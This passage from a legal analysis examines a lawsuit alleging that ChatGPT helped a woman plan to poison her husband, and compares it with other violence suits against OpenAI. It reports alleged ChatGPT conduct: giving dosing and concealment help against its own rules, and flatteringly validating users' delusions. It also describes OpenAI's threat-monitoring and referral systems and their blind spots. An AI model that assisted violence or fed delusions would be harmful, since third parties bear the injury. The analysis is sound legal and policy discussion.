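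Her silence could make her messages easier to use as evidence. Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that it is true. California makes an exception for statements that expose the speaker to criminal liability, but only if the speaker is unavailable to testify. A witness who invokes the right against self-incrimination counts as unavailable. Many of her messages are questions, which may not be hearsay because they usually assert nothing. The hearsay rule should not exclude ChatGPT's replies, because James Gates would offer them to show what ChatGPT told her, whether or not it was accurate.

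If she testified, she could deny the poisoning or say that she had researched it out of fear and never acted. Jurors who believed her would have to reject his case against OpenAI.

The full chat logs would help answer this question and the later ones. OpenAI might resist producing them under the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute that generally stops email and messaging services from giving private litigants the contents of users' messages. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the statute applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether to unseal logs already before the court, in lawsuits over a mass shooting in British Columbia, so her ruling does not settle what OpenAI must give James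 Gates. But a state judge in San Francisco had already ordered the company to produce an alleged stalker's chats, and together the two decisions make it hard for OpenAI to refuse outright.

### The substantial factor test

To link ChatGPT to the alleged poisoning, James Gates must show that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in his injury. California's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause or the main one.

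Conduct usually doesn't count as a cause of harm that would have happened without it. An exception applies when independent causes were each enough to produce the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. For most of the Gates allegations, jurors would have to decide whether James Gates would still have been hurt if ChatGPT had refused to help.

### Information that was already public

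OpenAI could argue that Cheryl Gates's husband would have been harmed even without ChatGPT, because she could have learned the same facts from a search engine or a toxicology textbook. After a victim's widow sued over the Florida State University shooting, a company spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given factual answers "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" (Fortune, 2026).

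There is some evidence that the wife could have found the information without ChatGPT. According to NTD, investigators said she had also used other online tools. If her browser history shows that she had already read a fact elsewhere, ChatGPT repeating it probably changed nothing. She could also have tried another chatbot. In the British Columbia litigation, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the killer's requests more than 1,800 times, according to 凤凰网. After a series of safety messages, the killer complained about the new version and said she would switch to other AI tools. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. The company can cite this as evidence that a determined user who is refused will look elsewhere.

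But even when information is public, a particular person may not find it, understand it or trust it. The facts may be scattered across technical sources, and a search engine does not normally apply them to one man's weight or reassure the person searching. Refusals can also delay a user, and in that time she might lose her nerve or someone might notice. OpenAI's figures from British Columbia do not show how often a refusal leads to either outcome.

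In reply, James Gates can point to the "personalized plan" that ChatGPT allegedly created after fueling his wife's delusions, according to Law360's summary of the complaint. The widow in the Florida case makes a related argument in her complaint, quoted by CyberScoop, that the gunman's questions "cumulatively" gave reason to suspect a plan. Her argument bears mainly on whether OpenAI should have noticed the danger and does not show that the answers made the shooting possible. James Gates needs evidence that ChatGPT's answers made possible what his wife allegedly did.

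### Information, planning and encouragement

General information, such as a statement that a garden plant is poisonous, is the hardest to treat as a substantial factor in the harm, because it probably made no difference to what happened. The reported exchanges about preparation and autopsies concern a plant, but the arrest warrant names prescription medicines. If Cheryl Gates never used the plant, ChatGPT's answers about it could not have directly caused her husband's illness, however reckless they were.

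The alleged help with planning is a more promising basis for James Gates's claim. If his wife's handwritten dosage plans match ChatGPT's alleged calculations, or if she bought supplies from the local shops that it named, according to iHeartRadio's digest of the news coverage, jurors could infer that she used its advice in her notes and perhaps in preparing the drink. OpenAI would point out that Gates survived without treatment, which would be unexpected if she had followed a plan for a lethal dose. He could answer that she carried out the plan badly, or used part of it to make him pass out.

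Advice on concealment does not make a poison work, but it can still contribute to the harm. A person who expects to get away with a crime is more likely to commit it and to repeat it. But such advice could not have caused any of the poisonings if the wife received it only after the last one.

Encouragement could have influenced every alleged attempt, whichever substance she used, because it concerns her motive. It is also the hardest contribution to prove. The marriage was already failing, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologize rather than willingness to kill. Cheryl Gates would be the best witness to whether ChatGPT changed her mind, but she could hardly say that it did without confessing. Her husband's lawyers would need to find a change over time in the logs, for example from general resentment to talk of self-defense soon after ChatGPT called him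 dangerous.

James Gates alleges that the attempts began in June 2025, but the drug research described in the police affidavit began on 8 July. Unless earlier chats exist, ChatGPT's answers about drugs cannot have contributed to anything in June. An attempt in June would also suggest that his wife was willing to poison him before she had those answers. His case may be stronger if he concentrates on July and August, though he would then be claiming for fewer injuries.

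Courts can separate harms in this way even when they come from the same conversations. In the lawsuits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, for example, the state case centers on whether ChatGPT contributed to his killing of his mother, and the federal case on whether it contributed to his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026).

The jurors could find that one well-documented calculation was a substantial factor in the harm, or that some combination of information, planning and encouragement was. They would not have to find that all three were substantial factors. But a judge might remove some kinds of help from the case, perhaps by treating ChatGPT's opinions about the marriage as protected speech, and the plaintiff would then have to prove causation with the rest.

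### When another person's crime breaks the chain

Even if ChatGPT contributed to the harm, OpenAI could argue that Cheryl Gates's alleged crime was a superseding cause, a later act that ends an earlier party's legal responsibility. To establish this defense, OpenAI would have to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation it had created to commit this type of crime.

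Someone else's crime does not automatically break the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the harm. In *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), a doctor allegedly failed to recognize that a baby's injuries came from abuse and sent her home, where her mother and the mother's partner hurt her again. The California Supreme Court allowed the claim against the doctor to go ahead. A careful doctor would have feared more abuse, and the court relied on the principle that a crime does not excuse conduct if the likelihood of that crime is what makes the conduct careless.

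The same reasoning applies strongly to the alleged instructions. The main reason to withhold a lethal calculation is that someone might use it to kill, and OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited such calculations. A poisoning would therefore be the risk that made it careless to give the answer.

The argument is less persuasive when applied to ChatGPT's encouragement. A chatbot that always takes the user's side may foreseeably damage a marriage or lead to rash decisions, but very few people would poison a spouse because a chatbot flattered them. If jurors blamed OpenAI only for sycophancy, they could more easily find the alleged crime too extraordinary to hold the company responsible. This gives James Gates another reason to build his case around ChatGPT's alleged help with the planning.

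OpenAI has made similar arguments in pending cases, though it has not always called them superseding cause. Its spokesperson said that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" in Florida, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*. The company argued in court there that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360. Even if that is true, a similar argument would not settle the issue in California, where the question is whether OpenAI could foresee this type of crime, not whether it knew about one user's plan.

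OpenAI has said that the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia involves "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The company was arguing that Canadian courts should hear the lawsuits over the shooting, but it could use the same list to spread the blame at trial. It has fewer other parties to blame in the Gates case, where the obvious one is Cheryl Gates.

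### Dividing fault and damages

If the jurors blamed both Cheryl Gates and OpenAI, they would assign each a percentage of the fault. She is not part of the lawsuit, but California lets jurors assign fault to people who are not defendants, so OpenAI could still ask them to give her a large share. The company could deny that she poisoned anyone and also argue that, if she did, she is mostly to blame.

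Under Proposition 51, which California voters approved in 1986, a defendant pays damages for pain, fear and other non-economic harm only in proportion to its share of the fault. But each party at fault can be liable for all of the plaintiff's economic losses, such as lost wages and medical bills.

Suppose the jury awards $200,000 for economic losses and $800,000 for non-economic harm, and assigns 80 percent of the fault to Cheryl Gates and 20 percent to OpenAI. (These figures are invented.) OpenAI would owe the full $200,000 plus a fifth of the $800,000, or $360,000. James Gates would have to sue his wife to recover the other $640,000, and she might not be able to pay it. Because he had no medical treatment, his economic losses may be small, so the amount OpenAI owes could depend largely on its share of the fault.

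In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man was attacked outside a bar with poor security. The jury put 75 percent of the fault on the attacker, 20 percent on the bar and 5 percent on the victim, and an appeals court limited the bar's payment for non-economic harm to its 20 percent share. A jury might treat OpenAI similarly. It might be harsher if it decided that ChatGPT had helped plan the attack, since the bar had only failed to prevent one.

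OpenAI could lose this protection if the jury found it acted intentionally. The California Supreme Court held in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) that Proposition 51 does not reduce the liability of people who commit intentional wrongs. A claim that OpenAI knowingly aided a poisoning could therefore be worth more than a negligence claim, but would be much harder to prove. The division would also not apply to punitive damages, because they punish each defendant for its own conduct.

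On this one issue, James Gates might prefer North Carolina law. North Carolina generally lets a plaintiff collect the whole award, including non-economic damages, from any party whose wrongdoing contributed to a single injury. OpenAI would then bear the risk that Cheryl Gates could not pay.

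## OpenAI's response and the demand that it detect planned violence

OpenAI has so far responded publicly to James Gates in only a few sentences. A spokesperson called safety a top priority and said the company had banned the user and given police information "as part of their investigation into this case", according to Daily Pioneer. OpenAI added that it had expanded crisis resources and strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards, 102.5 The Lake reports. It also said it was working with mental health experts to recognize vulnerable users who are becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, according to 凤凰网. James Gates says his wife was vulnerable even though she did not fit the usual picture of a vulnerable user.

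### When OpenAI banned the account

OpenAI gave no date for the ban. The phrase "as part of their investigation" suggests that police were already investigating when the company gave them information, but the ban could have come before or after that.

If OpenAI banned Cheryl Gates in July or August 2025 because its own systems had flagged her, detection worked and the question is why the company did nothing more. If it acted only after police contacted it, its systems either missed at least 25 alleged conversations about poison or flagged them without any result. The later date seems more likely, because a company that had caught the user itself would have good reason to say so. But this is weak evidence, because companies facing a lawsuit often say as little as possible.

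In the quoted statement, OpenAI also does not address whether the screenshots are genuine or whether ChatGPT's replies broke its rules. It will have to deal with both questions if the case goes ahead. As of early December 2026, no news report had described a formal answer or demurrer from OpenAI. Its filings in other cases suggest what it may argue. In the Florida State University case, for example, it told the court that it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360.

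### How OpenAI looks for threats

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes a process that begins with automated systems scanning what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threats, and reasoning models, which can examine a conversation in more depth.

When the software flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer examines it along with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behavior. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for closer investigation. OpenAI bans users for serious violations, and they can appeal. It notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

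This monitoring is separate from ChatGPT's training to refuse dangerous requests. ChatGPT may refuse a question that the monitoring software doesn't flag, or answer one that it does. If the Gates excerpts are accurate, ChatGPT failed to refuse dangerous requests, but it is unknown whether the monitoring also failed.

### How the referral policy changed

In August 2025, while Cheryl Gates was allegedly researching poisons, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. By April 2026, it had dropped the word "may" and, probably more importantly, changed what counted as imminent.

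O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the change in a February letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI had banned the killer's account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". It had since made its criteria more flexible to account for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it were found under the new criteria.

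The June 2025 decision is the best available guide to how OpenAI would have treated Cheryl Gates that summer. Its reviewers did not refer that account, so they might well have only banned a woman who asked about poison and said she feared her husband. She could then have opened another account, as the Canadian killer did without OpenAI noticing until after the attack. Under the newer criteria, questions about a man of her husband's weight and about avoiding detection would have made a referral more likely, even if she never stated a plan.

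OpenAI extended the policy in July 2026, when it announced that it would notify parents with linked accounts if their teenager broke its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). On 30 October, six days before James Gates sued, the company disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September.

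That figure is weak evidence of whether the policy works. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not give a total for any earlier quarter or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Many of the referrals may have prevented attacks, or many may have been mistakes. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans or chats it ends. The journalist Harrison Dupré, in *Too Little, Too Late*, had called its April commitments "unobjectionable", though her title implies that they came too late.

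### How refusal training changed after GPT-4o

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe completions, which teaches the model to withhold only the unsafe part of an answer. Older refusal training mostly taught a model to judge the request and then either answer or refuse, so a user who gave an innocent-sounding reason could get a full answer.

The newer method suits a case like the one Gates alleges because it depends less on working out the user's motive. That doesn't show how reliably GPT-5 withheld dangerous detail in its first weeks, but her logs from August and September 2025 may provide some evidence.

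OpenAI's more recent changes have ChatGPT take a user's other conversations into account. OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026, and in October it said ChatGPT would answer more conservatively when recent chats contained warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company did not define those signs and said it was still working on how to recognize them reliably.

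### The order James Gates wants

The order sought in the lawsuit, as 凤凰网 reports it, would require OpenAI to "detect and interrupt" planned violence, but not to have a person read the conversations or to call the police. OpenAI has already announced similar measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. These measures cover adults as well as teenagers (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026).

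OpenAI can therefore argue that the order is unnecessary. California courts generally grant an injunction only to prevent future harm, and Cheryl Gates has lost her account. James Gates can reply that an order is still needed because a company may withdraw a voluntary safeguard at any time, but a court can punish it for disobeying an order. He can also point out that "fixating" poorly describes someone who asks calm, practical questions about poison between chats about work and gardening.

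He may have trouble showing that he is entitled to an order protecting the public. California's Unfair Competition Law allows such orders, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. A small loss is enough, but pain and fear do not count, and he had no medical treatment to pay for.

The wording would also need work, because no company can detect every user who is planning violence and a judge should not order the impossible. A workable order would specify procedures, such as testing ChatGPT on long conversations that move from fear to planning and reviewing the most serious flags within a set time. A South Korean lawyer, 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, recommends that AI companies decide in advance who will judge a threat and by what criteria, and that they keep a record nobody can alter later.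 The court could require such records without deciding each case itself. British Columbia's government is seeking a similar order against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge.

### Ending a chat, reading it and calling the police

"Interrupt" could cover several responses with very different drawbacks. The mildest is to end the chat, which software can do without anyone reading the conversation. An innocent user can then start a new chat, but so can a poisoner, who may also have learned which words to avoid. An abrupt ending could also cut off a frightened spouse who was asking for help, so the final message should at least include a crisis line and emergency number.

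Human review is better at distinguishing a novelist from someone planning a poisoning, but it means a stranger reads chats the user thought were private. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI misled them about this privacy and let outside companies review conversations without consent. It is unclear how much of the alleged review was for safety.

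Reporting a user to the police can save a life, but it can also put an innocent person in jail if the report is mistaken. OpenAI cites a Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals help. According to Rijo, the company told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his young son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

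If that is true, OpenAI should change the practice. Investigators need both sides of a conversation to tell whether a user proposed a plan or went along with a suggestion. In the Gates case, ChatGPT's replies could also be evidence against OpenAI, so the company should not decide whether to leave them out.

### An illustration of false alarms

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if very few users are planning violence. Suppose that 1,200 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or one in a million, are planning violence, and that a detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. (These rates are invented.) The detector would flag about 1.2 million people, and about 1,190 of them, or roughly one in a thousand, would be planning violence.

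Now suppose a reviewer checks each flag and keeps 95 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the false alarms. A second reviewer with the same accuracy then checks the flags the first one kept.

| Stage | Planning violence | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,190 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% |
| After one review | 1,130 | 12,000 | 9% |
| After two reviews | 1,070 | 120 | 90% |

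The reviews make a referral to police far easier to justify, but at five minutes each, the first round would take 100,000 hours a week, the work of about 2,500 full-time reviewers. The detector misses about 12 of the 1,200 dangerous people, and the reviews mistakenly clear others, bringing the total missed to about 130.

OpenAI may already have made that kind of mistake when an employee allegedly restored the account of Jane Doe's stalker. Her lawsuit says the company's system had flagged him for "mass casualty weapons", according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*.

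The table is also optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes. The software and both reviewers might misjudge a crime writer's research for the same reason. If the second reviewer reads only the excerpt that misled the first, the extra check may achieve very little. Showing that reviewer the user's other conversations would help more, but it would further invade the user's privacy.

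Reducing false alarms at the start would make the biggest difference. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of innocent users instead of 0.1 percent, the first reviewers would have about 120,000 cases instead of 1.2 million. Raising the catch rate from 99 to 100 percent would find only 12 more people. But a detector that flags fewer innocent users usually misses more real cases. OpenAI's filters for harmful replies missed some because a classifier underestimated how serious they were, and in August 2025 the company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

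The illustration concerns predicting which people are planning violence, which is much harder than recognizing a dangerous request. A mistaken refusal also does little harm to someone who is merely curious. These are good reasons to use a low threshold for withholding dangerous details, a higher one for ending a chat or sending it to a reviewer, and a very high one for calling the police.

### Privacy and safety

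If monitoring makes people afraid to confide in ChatGPT, the loss could be serious for a woman deciding whether to leave a violent husband, or for someone who is horrified by their own unwanted thoughts of hurting a relative and needs help. Scanning for murder plots could also make it easier for a government to demand scanning for political dissent.

Those who want OpenAI to detect planned violence reply that it already scans conversations. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, tells users that the company monitors compliance "with privacy safeguards in place". An order to interrupt some chats would mainly change what happens after a conversation is flagged. The potential victim also has interests, and James Gates never agreed to risk his life to keep his wife's chats private.

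The safety argument is convincing for refusing requests and automatically ending conversations, since neither requires showing a conversation to anyone. The privacy objection is much stronger against routine human review and referrals to police. A judge could reduce the risk to privacy by limiting any order to violence against identifiable people and by requiring OpenAI to delete flags soon after reviewers dismiss them, unless a court needs them as evidence.

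A clear order might also counter the incentive not to look for threats. 정 observes that a company that actively looks for threats may face more liability than one that never looks, because it has taken control of the risk. He adds that under South Korean law, a company may face a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports a user. If a court required a particular level of monitoring, OpenAI could not reduce its liability by monitoring less, though the order would not bind its competitors.

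### Deleting a retired model

The demand for algorithmic disgorgement is harder to defend. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but said that outside developers could keep using it for the time being. If they still can, deleting the model would have some practical effect, because the same weaknesses could appear in other companies' products.

But deleting GPT-4o would not affect the models people now use in ChatGPT. Some of them may have been trained on GPT-4o's output, and a court could in theory order OpenAI to delete those too. Tracing that influence would be very difficult, and destroying a series of later models over one alleged poisoning would be out of proportion.

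Another obstacle for James Gates is that OpenAI does not appear to have built GPT-4o with anything it took from him. The California Supreme Court held in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that a private plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to strip a company of profits it did not take from the plaintiff. OpenAI would probably argue that the same principle applies to an order to delete a model, even though that order would not require it to pay money.

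Deleting GPT-4o early could also damage his own case, because his experts may need it to replay his wife's conversations. Plaintiffs in other lawsuits may need it too. The court should order OpenAI to preserve the model until those cases end. After that, a ban on offering GPT-4o to the public again without better safeguards would prevent most of the harm that deletion could, and researchers could still study what went wrong.

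## Other lawsuits over violence by ChatGPT users

James Gates is one of many people suing OpenAI over harm they connect to ChatGPT. In early September, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that plaintiffs had filed 30 new suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. Many of the other suits concern suicides. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that plaintiffs filed 13 more complaints on 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety.

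The Gates suit was also among the 13. Bernard and Hendrix date it to 14 October and link to the complaint. Their article appeared on 18 October, so the news reports that Gates sued on 5 November must be wrong. The press probably noticed the case that day. Tech Justice Law had announced the other three suits it filed that week but left his out of its press release.

Four groups of lawsuits are the most useful comparisons, because in each of them a ChatGPT user is said to have harmed someone else.

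### The killing of Suzanne Adams

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. They lived together in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco that December. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, called the suit the first to blame OpenAI for a homicide.

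According to Fortune, the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. He believed she was spying on him and had tried to poison him through his car's vents, and ChatGPT allegedly told him his suspicions were justified. Cheryl Gates reportedly had similar fears about her husband, but hers were less far-fetched because the marriage was failing and spouses do sometimes spy on each other. Soelberg's claims therefore warranted more doubt from ChatGPT than hers did.

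The estate's claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence are similar to those expected in the Gates case, but it also alleges wrongful death. The estate accuses Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, of approving GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. News reports do not list Microsoft as a defendant in the Gates suit. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was still training ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people towards "real-world support".

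The estate's main difficulty is the evidence of what ChatGPT said. The chats that Soelberg posted online do not discuss killing anyone, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. Unless the full logs contain something worse, the estate will have to prove that ChatGPT's validation alone helped cause a killing. This is also the hardest part of James Gates's case.

Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court, in a case that portrays him as both his mother's killer and a victim of the chatbot. In April 2026, a judge refused to pause that case. The suit over his mother's death is now part of California's coordinated proceeding.

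### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder, and he was awaiting trial in May 2026. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on the time and place that would endanger the most people (Martin, 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*).

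That month Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court. Madison Askins, a student the gunman wounded, has sued separately. Joshi claims that OpenAI "knew this would happen", which could mean that the company knew of Ikner's plan or that it knew some user would eventually get help with an attack from ChatGPT. The second claim is much easier to support, because OpenAI had written rules for users who ask about violence.

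In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, denying that it could have known the gunman's plan or had any duty to warn. That request mostly addresses the first version of her suit. A ruling for Joshi on the duty to warn would be relevant to James Gates's case, though a federal judge in Florida cannot bind a California court.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI in April 2026. Such inquiries are unusual, and a conviction would be difficult because prosecutors would ordinarily have to prove that someone at the company intended to help with a murder, not just that the company was careless. The inquiry could still affect the civil suits if investigators obtain internal documents that later become public. No report mentions a criminal inquiry into OpenAI over the Gates allegations, which North Carolina police treated as a case about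 Cheryl Gates alone.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: two relatives at home and six people at a school. Van Rootselaar then died by suicide. Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026) describes the attack as Canada's deadliest school shooting in almost four decades. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI, some of them in federal court in California.

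At first, public criticism centered on what OpenAI knew. In April 2026, Altman apologized to the town for the company's failure to alert police when it banned the killer's account in June 2025. The ban gives the plaintiffs proof that people at OpenAI examined the user's account months before the attack, which James Gates does not have, at least publicly.

ChatGPT's answers have since drawn attention as well. The magazine *Mother Jones* found that the killer had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*. OpenAI points to the many requests that ChatGPT refused.

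Both accounts could be true, because ChatGPT can refuse a persistent user hundreds of times and still give a few harmful answers. The refusals are some evidence that OpenAI took care, but they do not disprove a claim that one particular reply helped the killer. Similarly, evidence of earlier refusals would not refute the screenshots in the Gates complaint.

OpenAI wants the American suits dismissed so that Canadian courts can hear the cases. If the judge agrees, the American suits will end without a ruling on whether OpenAI was at fault. This argument is weaker against James Gates, who lives in the United States and sued OpenAI in its home city. A federal judge has ordered the release of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT, so the public may soon be able to compare ChatGPT's refusals with its answers.

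### Jane Doe's stalking suit

A woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), he allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports that described her as psychologically defective, abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. She says the model let him produce "lengthy, authoritative-seeming documents" faster than he could have alone.

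James Gates similarly alleges that ChatGPT suggested he had a psychiatric disorder and was dangerous. But Doe can more easily prove that the words caused harm, because her ex-boyfriend allegedly used the reports themselves to humiliate her. ChatGPT's remarks about James Gates could have hurt him only by changing how his wife behaved.

Doe's allegations about warnings are also stronger, because she says an OpenAI employee restored the man's account after software had shut it down. Police later arrested him, and a court found him unfit to stand trial on felony charges, according to her lawyers. Her lawyers asked for an emergency order because they feared he would soon be free.

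OpenAI agreed to suspend his account but resisted her other requests, including that it stop him from opening new accounts and tell her if he tried to return. On 13 April the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing in May. James Gates wants a permanent order covering everyone who uses ChatGPT, so a temporary order about one known user supports his request only slightly.

### How the cases compare

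Most entries in this table are allegations. "Warning" means that OpenAI's staff or systems had information that gave reason for concern about the user before or during the harm.

| Case | Who was harmed | Was the user delusional? | Practical help or validation? | Did OpenAI have warning? | Was the user convicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Suzanne Adams, killed | Yes, according to her estate | Validation | None reported | No, he died |
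| Florida State | Two people killed, several wounded | Not the main issue in reports | Practical help, according to prosecutors | Disputed | Awaiting trial in May 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge | Eight people killed, others wounded | Not the main issue in reports | Practical help, according to *Mother Jones*; OpenAI cites many refusals | Yes, it had banned the account | No, the killer died |
| Doe | Jane Doe, stalked | Yes, according to Doe | Both | Yes, according to Doe | No, a court found him unfit for trial |
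| Gates | James Gates, allegedly poisoned | Yes, according to her husband | Both | Unknown, because the date of the ban is not public | No, prosecutors dropped the charges |

Gates's case is unusual in its combination of facts. He survived, his wife is alive and free, and ChatGPT allegedly helped her plan to harm him specifically. Doe, Askins and the wounded at Tumbler Ridge also survived, but none of their cases involves a similar plan.

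James Gates survived, so he can describe his symptoms to a jury, but whether anyone attacked him is open to dispute. Although the quoted conversations deal directly with poisoning him, he has no blood test or medical record to show that it happened. In the Adams case, by contrast, nobody disputes that Adams died or that her son killed her, so the argument is about ChatGPT's influence.

Cheryl Gates could explain what she meant by her questions and whether she relied on ChatGPT's replies, though she might refuse to testify or deny that she poisoned her husband. The families suing over the violence in Greenwich and Tumbler Ridge cannot get such testimony because the users in those cases are dead.

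The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that the woman was indicted about a week after her husband sued. The October filing date makes that report harder to dismiss. It would mean a new indictment in October 2026, six months after prosecutors dropped the first charges. But no other news report mentions one, and she faced no charges as of 6 November, according to iHeartRadio's digest of the news coverage. 凤凰网 may have confused the events of October 2025 with those of 2026. Unless the court file in Charlotte shows otherwise, the best-supported account is that she faces no charges.

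The third difference, help aimed at one person, is probably the most useful to James Gates. If a court limited OpenAI's duty to people identified in the conversations, he would be covered, since his wife allegedly asked about a man of roughly his size and called him her husband. That duty would exclude most victims of the two shootings unless the logs contain their names, so their lawyers will want one that covers the public.

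Although Gates was identifiable, that does not mean OpenAI knew he was in danger. Doe and the Tumbler Ridge families have much more evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger in their cases. If they win because OpenAI's staff ignored a warning, the decision may not help Gates much unless he finds that someone reviewed his wife's account in time. A ruling that OpenAI must take care that ChatGPT's answers don't harm non-users would help him far more. The Adams case could lead to such a ruling because Adams was also a non-user and a relative of the user.

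The column on delusions is the least reliable. Law360 summarizes the Gates complaint as saying that ChatGPT fueled Cheryl Gates's delusions, but her husband's lawyers wrote the complaint, and no public medical evidence shows that she was delusional. The claim also creates a problem for his case, because a deluded user may not have understood what she was doing, and his lawyers will want to present her as someone who carefully followed a plan. Both can be true, since people can plan carefully because of a false belief, but a jury may find one easier to accept than the other.

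### The claim that this is the tenth homicide

The Tom's Guide headline on the lawsuit called it "the 10th homicide" that ChatGPT has been accused of abetting in less than two years. The headline is wrong in at least one respect, because nobody died in the Gates case.

The figure of ten is also hard to reproduce. The attacks in Greenwich, Tallahassee and Tumbler Ridge number three, and they killed 11 people, not counting the attackers. There are more than 30 lawsuits, nearly all from Tumbler Ridge. The headline's phrase "less than two years" also suggests that the ten are something other than lawsuits, since the lawsuits would span less than one year if Carrier Management was right that the first homicide suit against OpenAI came in December 2025.

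A count of attacks linked to ChatGPT may include criminal cases in which ChatGPT is only part of the evidence. For example, a Massachusetts teenager is charged with murdering members of his family, and prosecutors allege that he used ChatGPT to create dark fantasies, according to IBTimes UK's *Massachusetts Teen Arjun Aravind Used ChatGPT to Script Chilling Gothic Murder Stories* (2026). Including that case brings the count to four. But the prosecutors are accusing the teenager, not OpenAI. Writing violent stories with a chatbot is also very different from getting its help with a killing, and plenty of people who write such stories never hurt anyone.

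The word "abetting" is also a problem, because in criminal law it usually means helping on purpose. The Adams estate mainly alleges that a badly designed product made a sick man worse. Listing Adams's death with the Gates allegations as "abetting" treats quite different accusations as the same.

The Gates suit is one of several alleging that ChatGPT encouraged or helped a user to harm someone else, and people died in at least three of the attacks. This description is more accurate than the headline, which is unreliable as a statistic. Even a correct total would not show how often ChatGPT contributes to violence. More than a billion people use it, so some killers will have used it by chance, and lawyers and reporters now look for chat logs after a notorious crime.

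### California's coordinated proceeding

Because of the number of lawsuits, a single judge may manage James Gates's case along with many others in a group called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. The procedure resembles the federal system for mass lawsuits over drugs or medical devices, and each plaintiff keeps a separate case.

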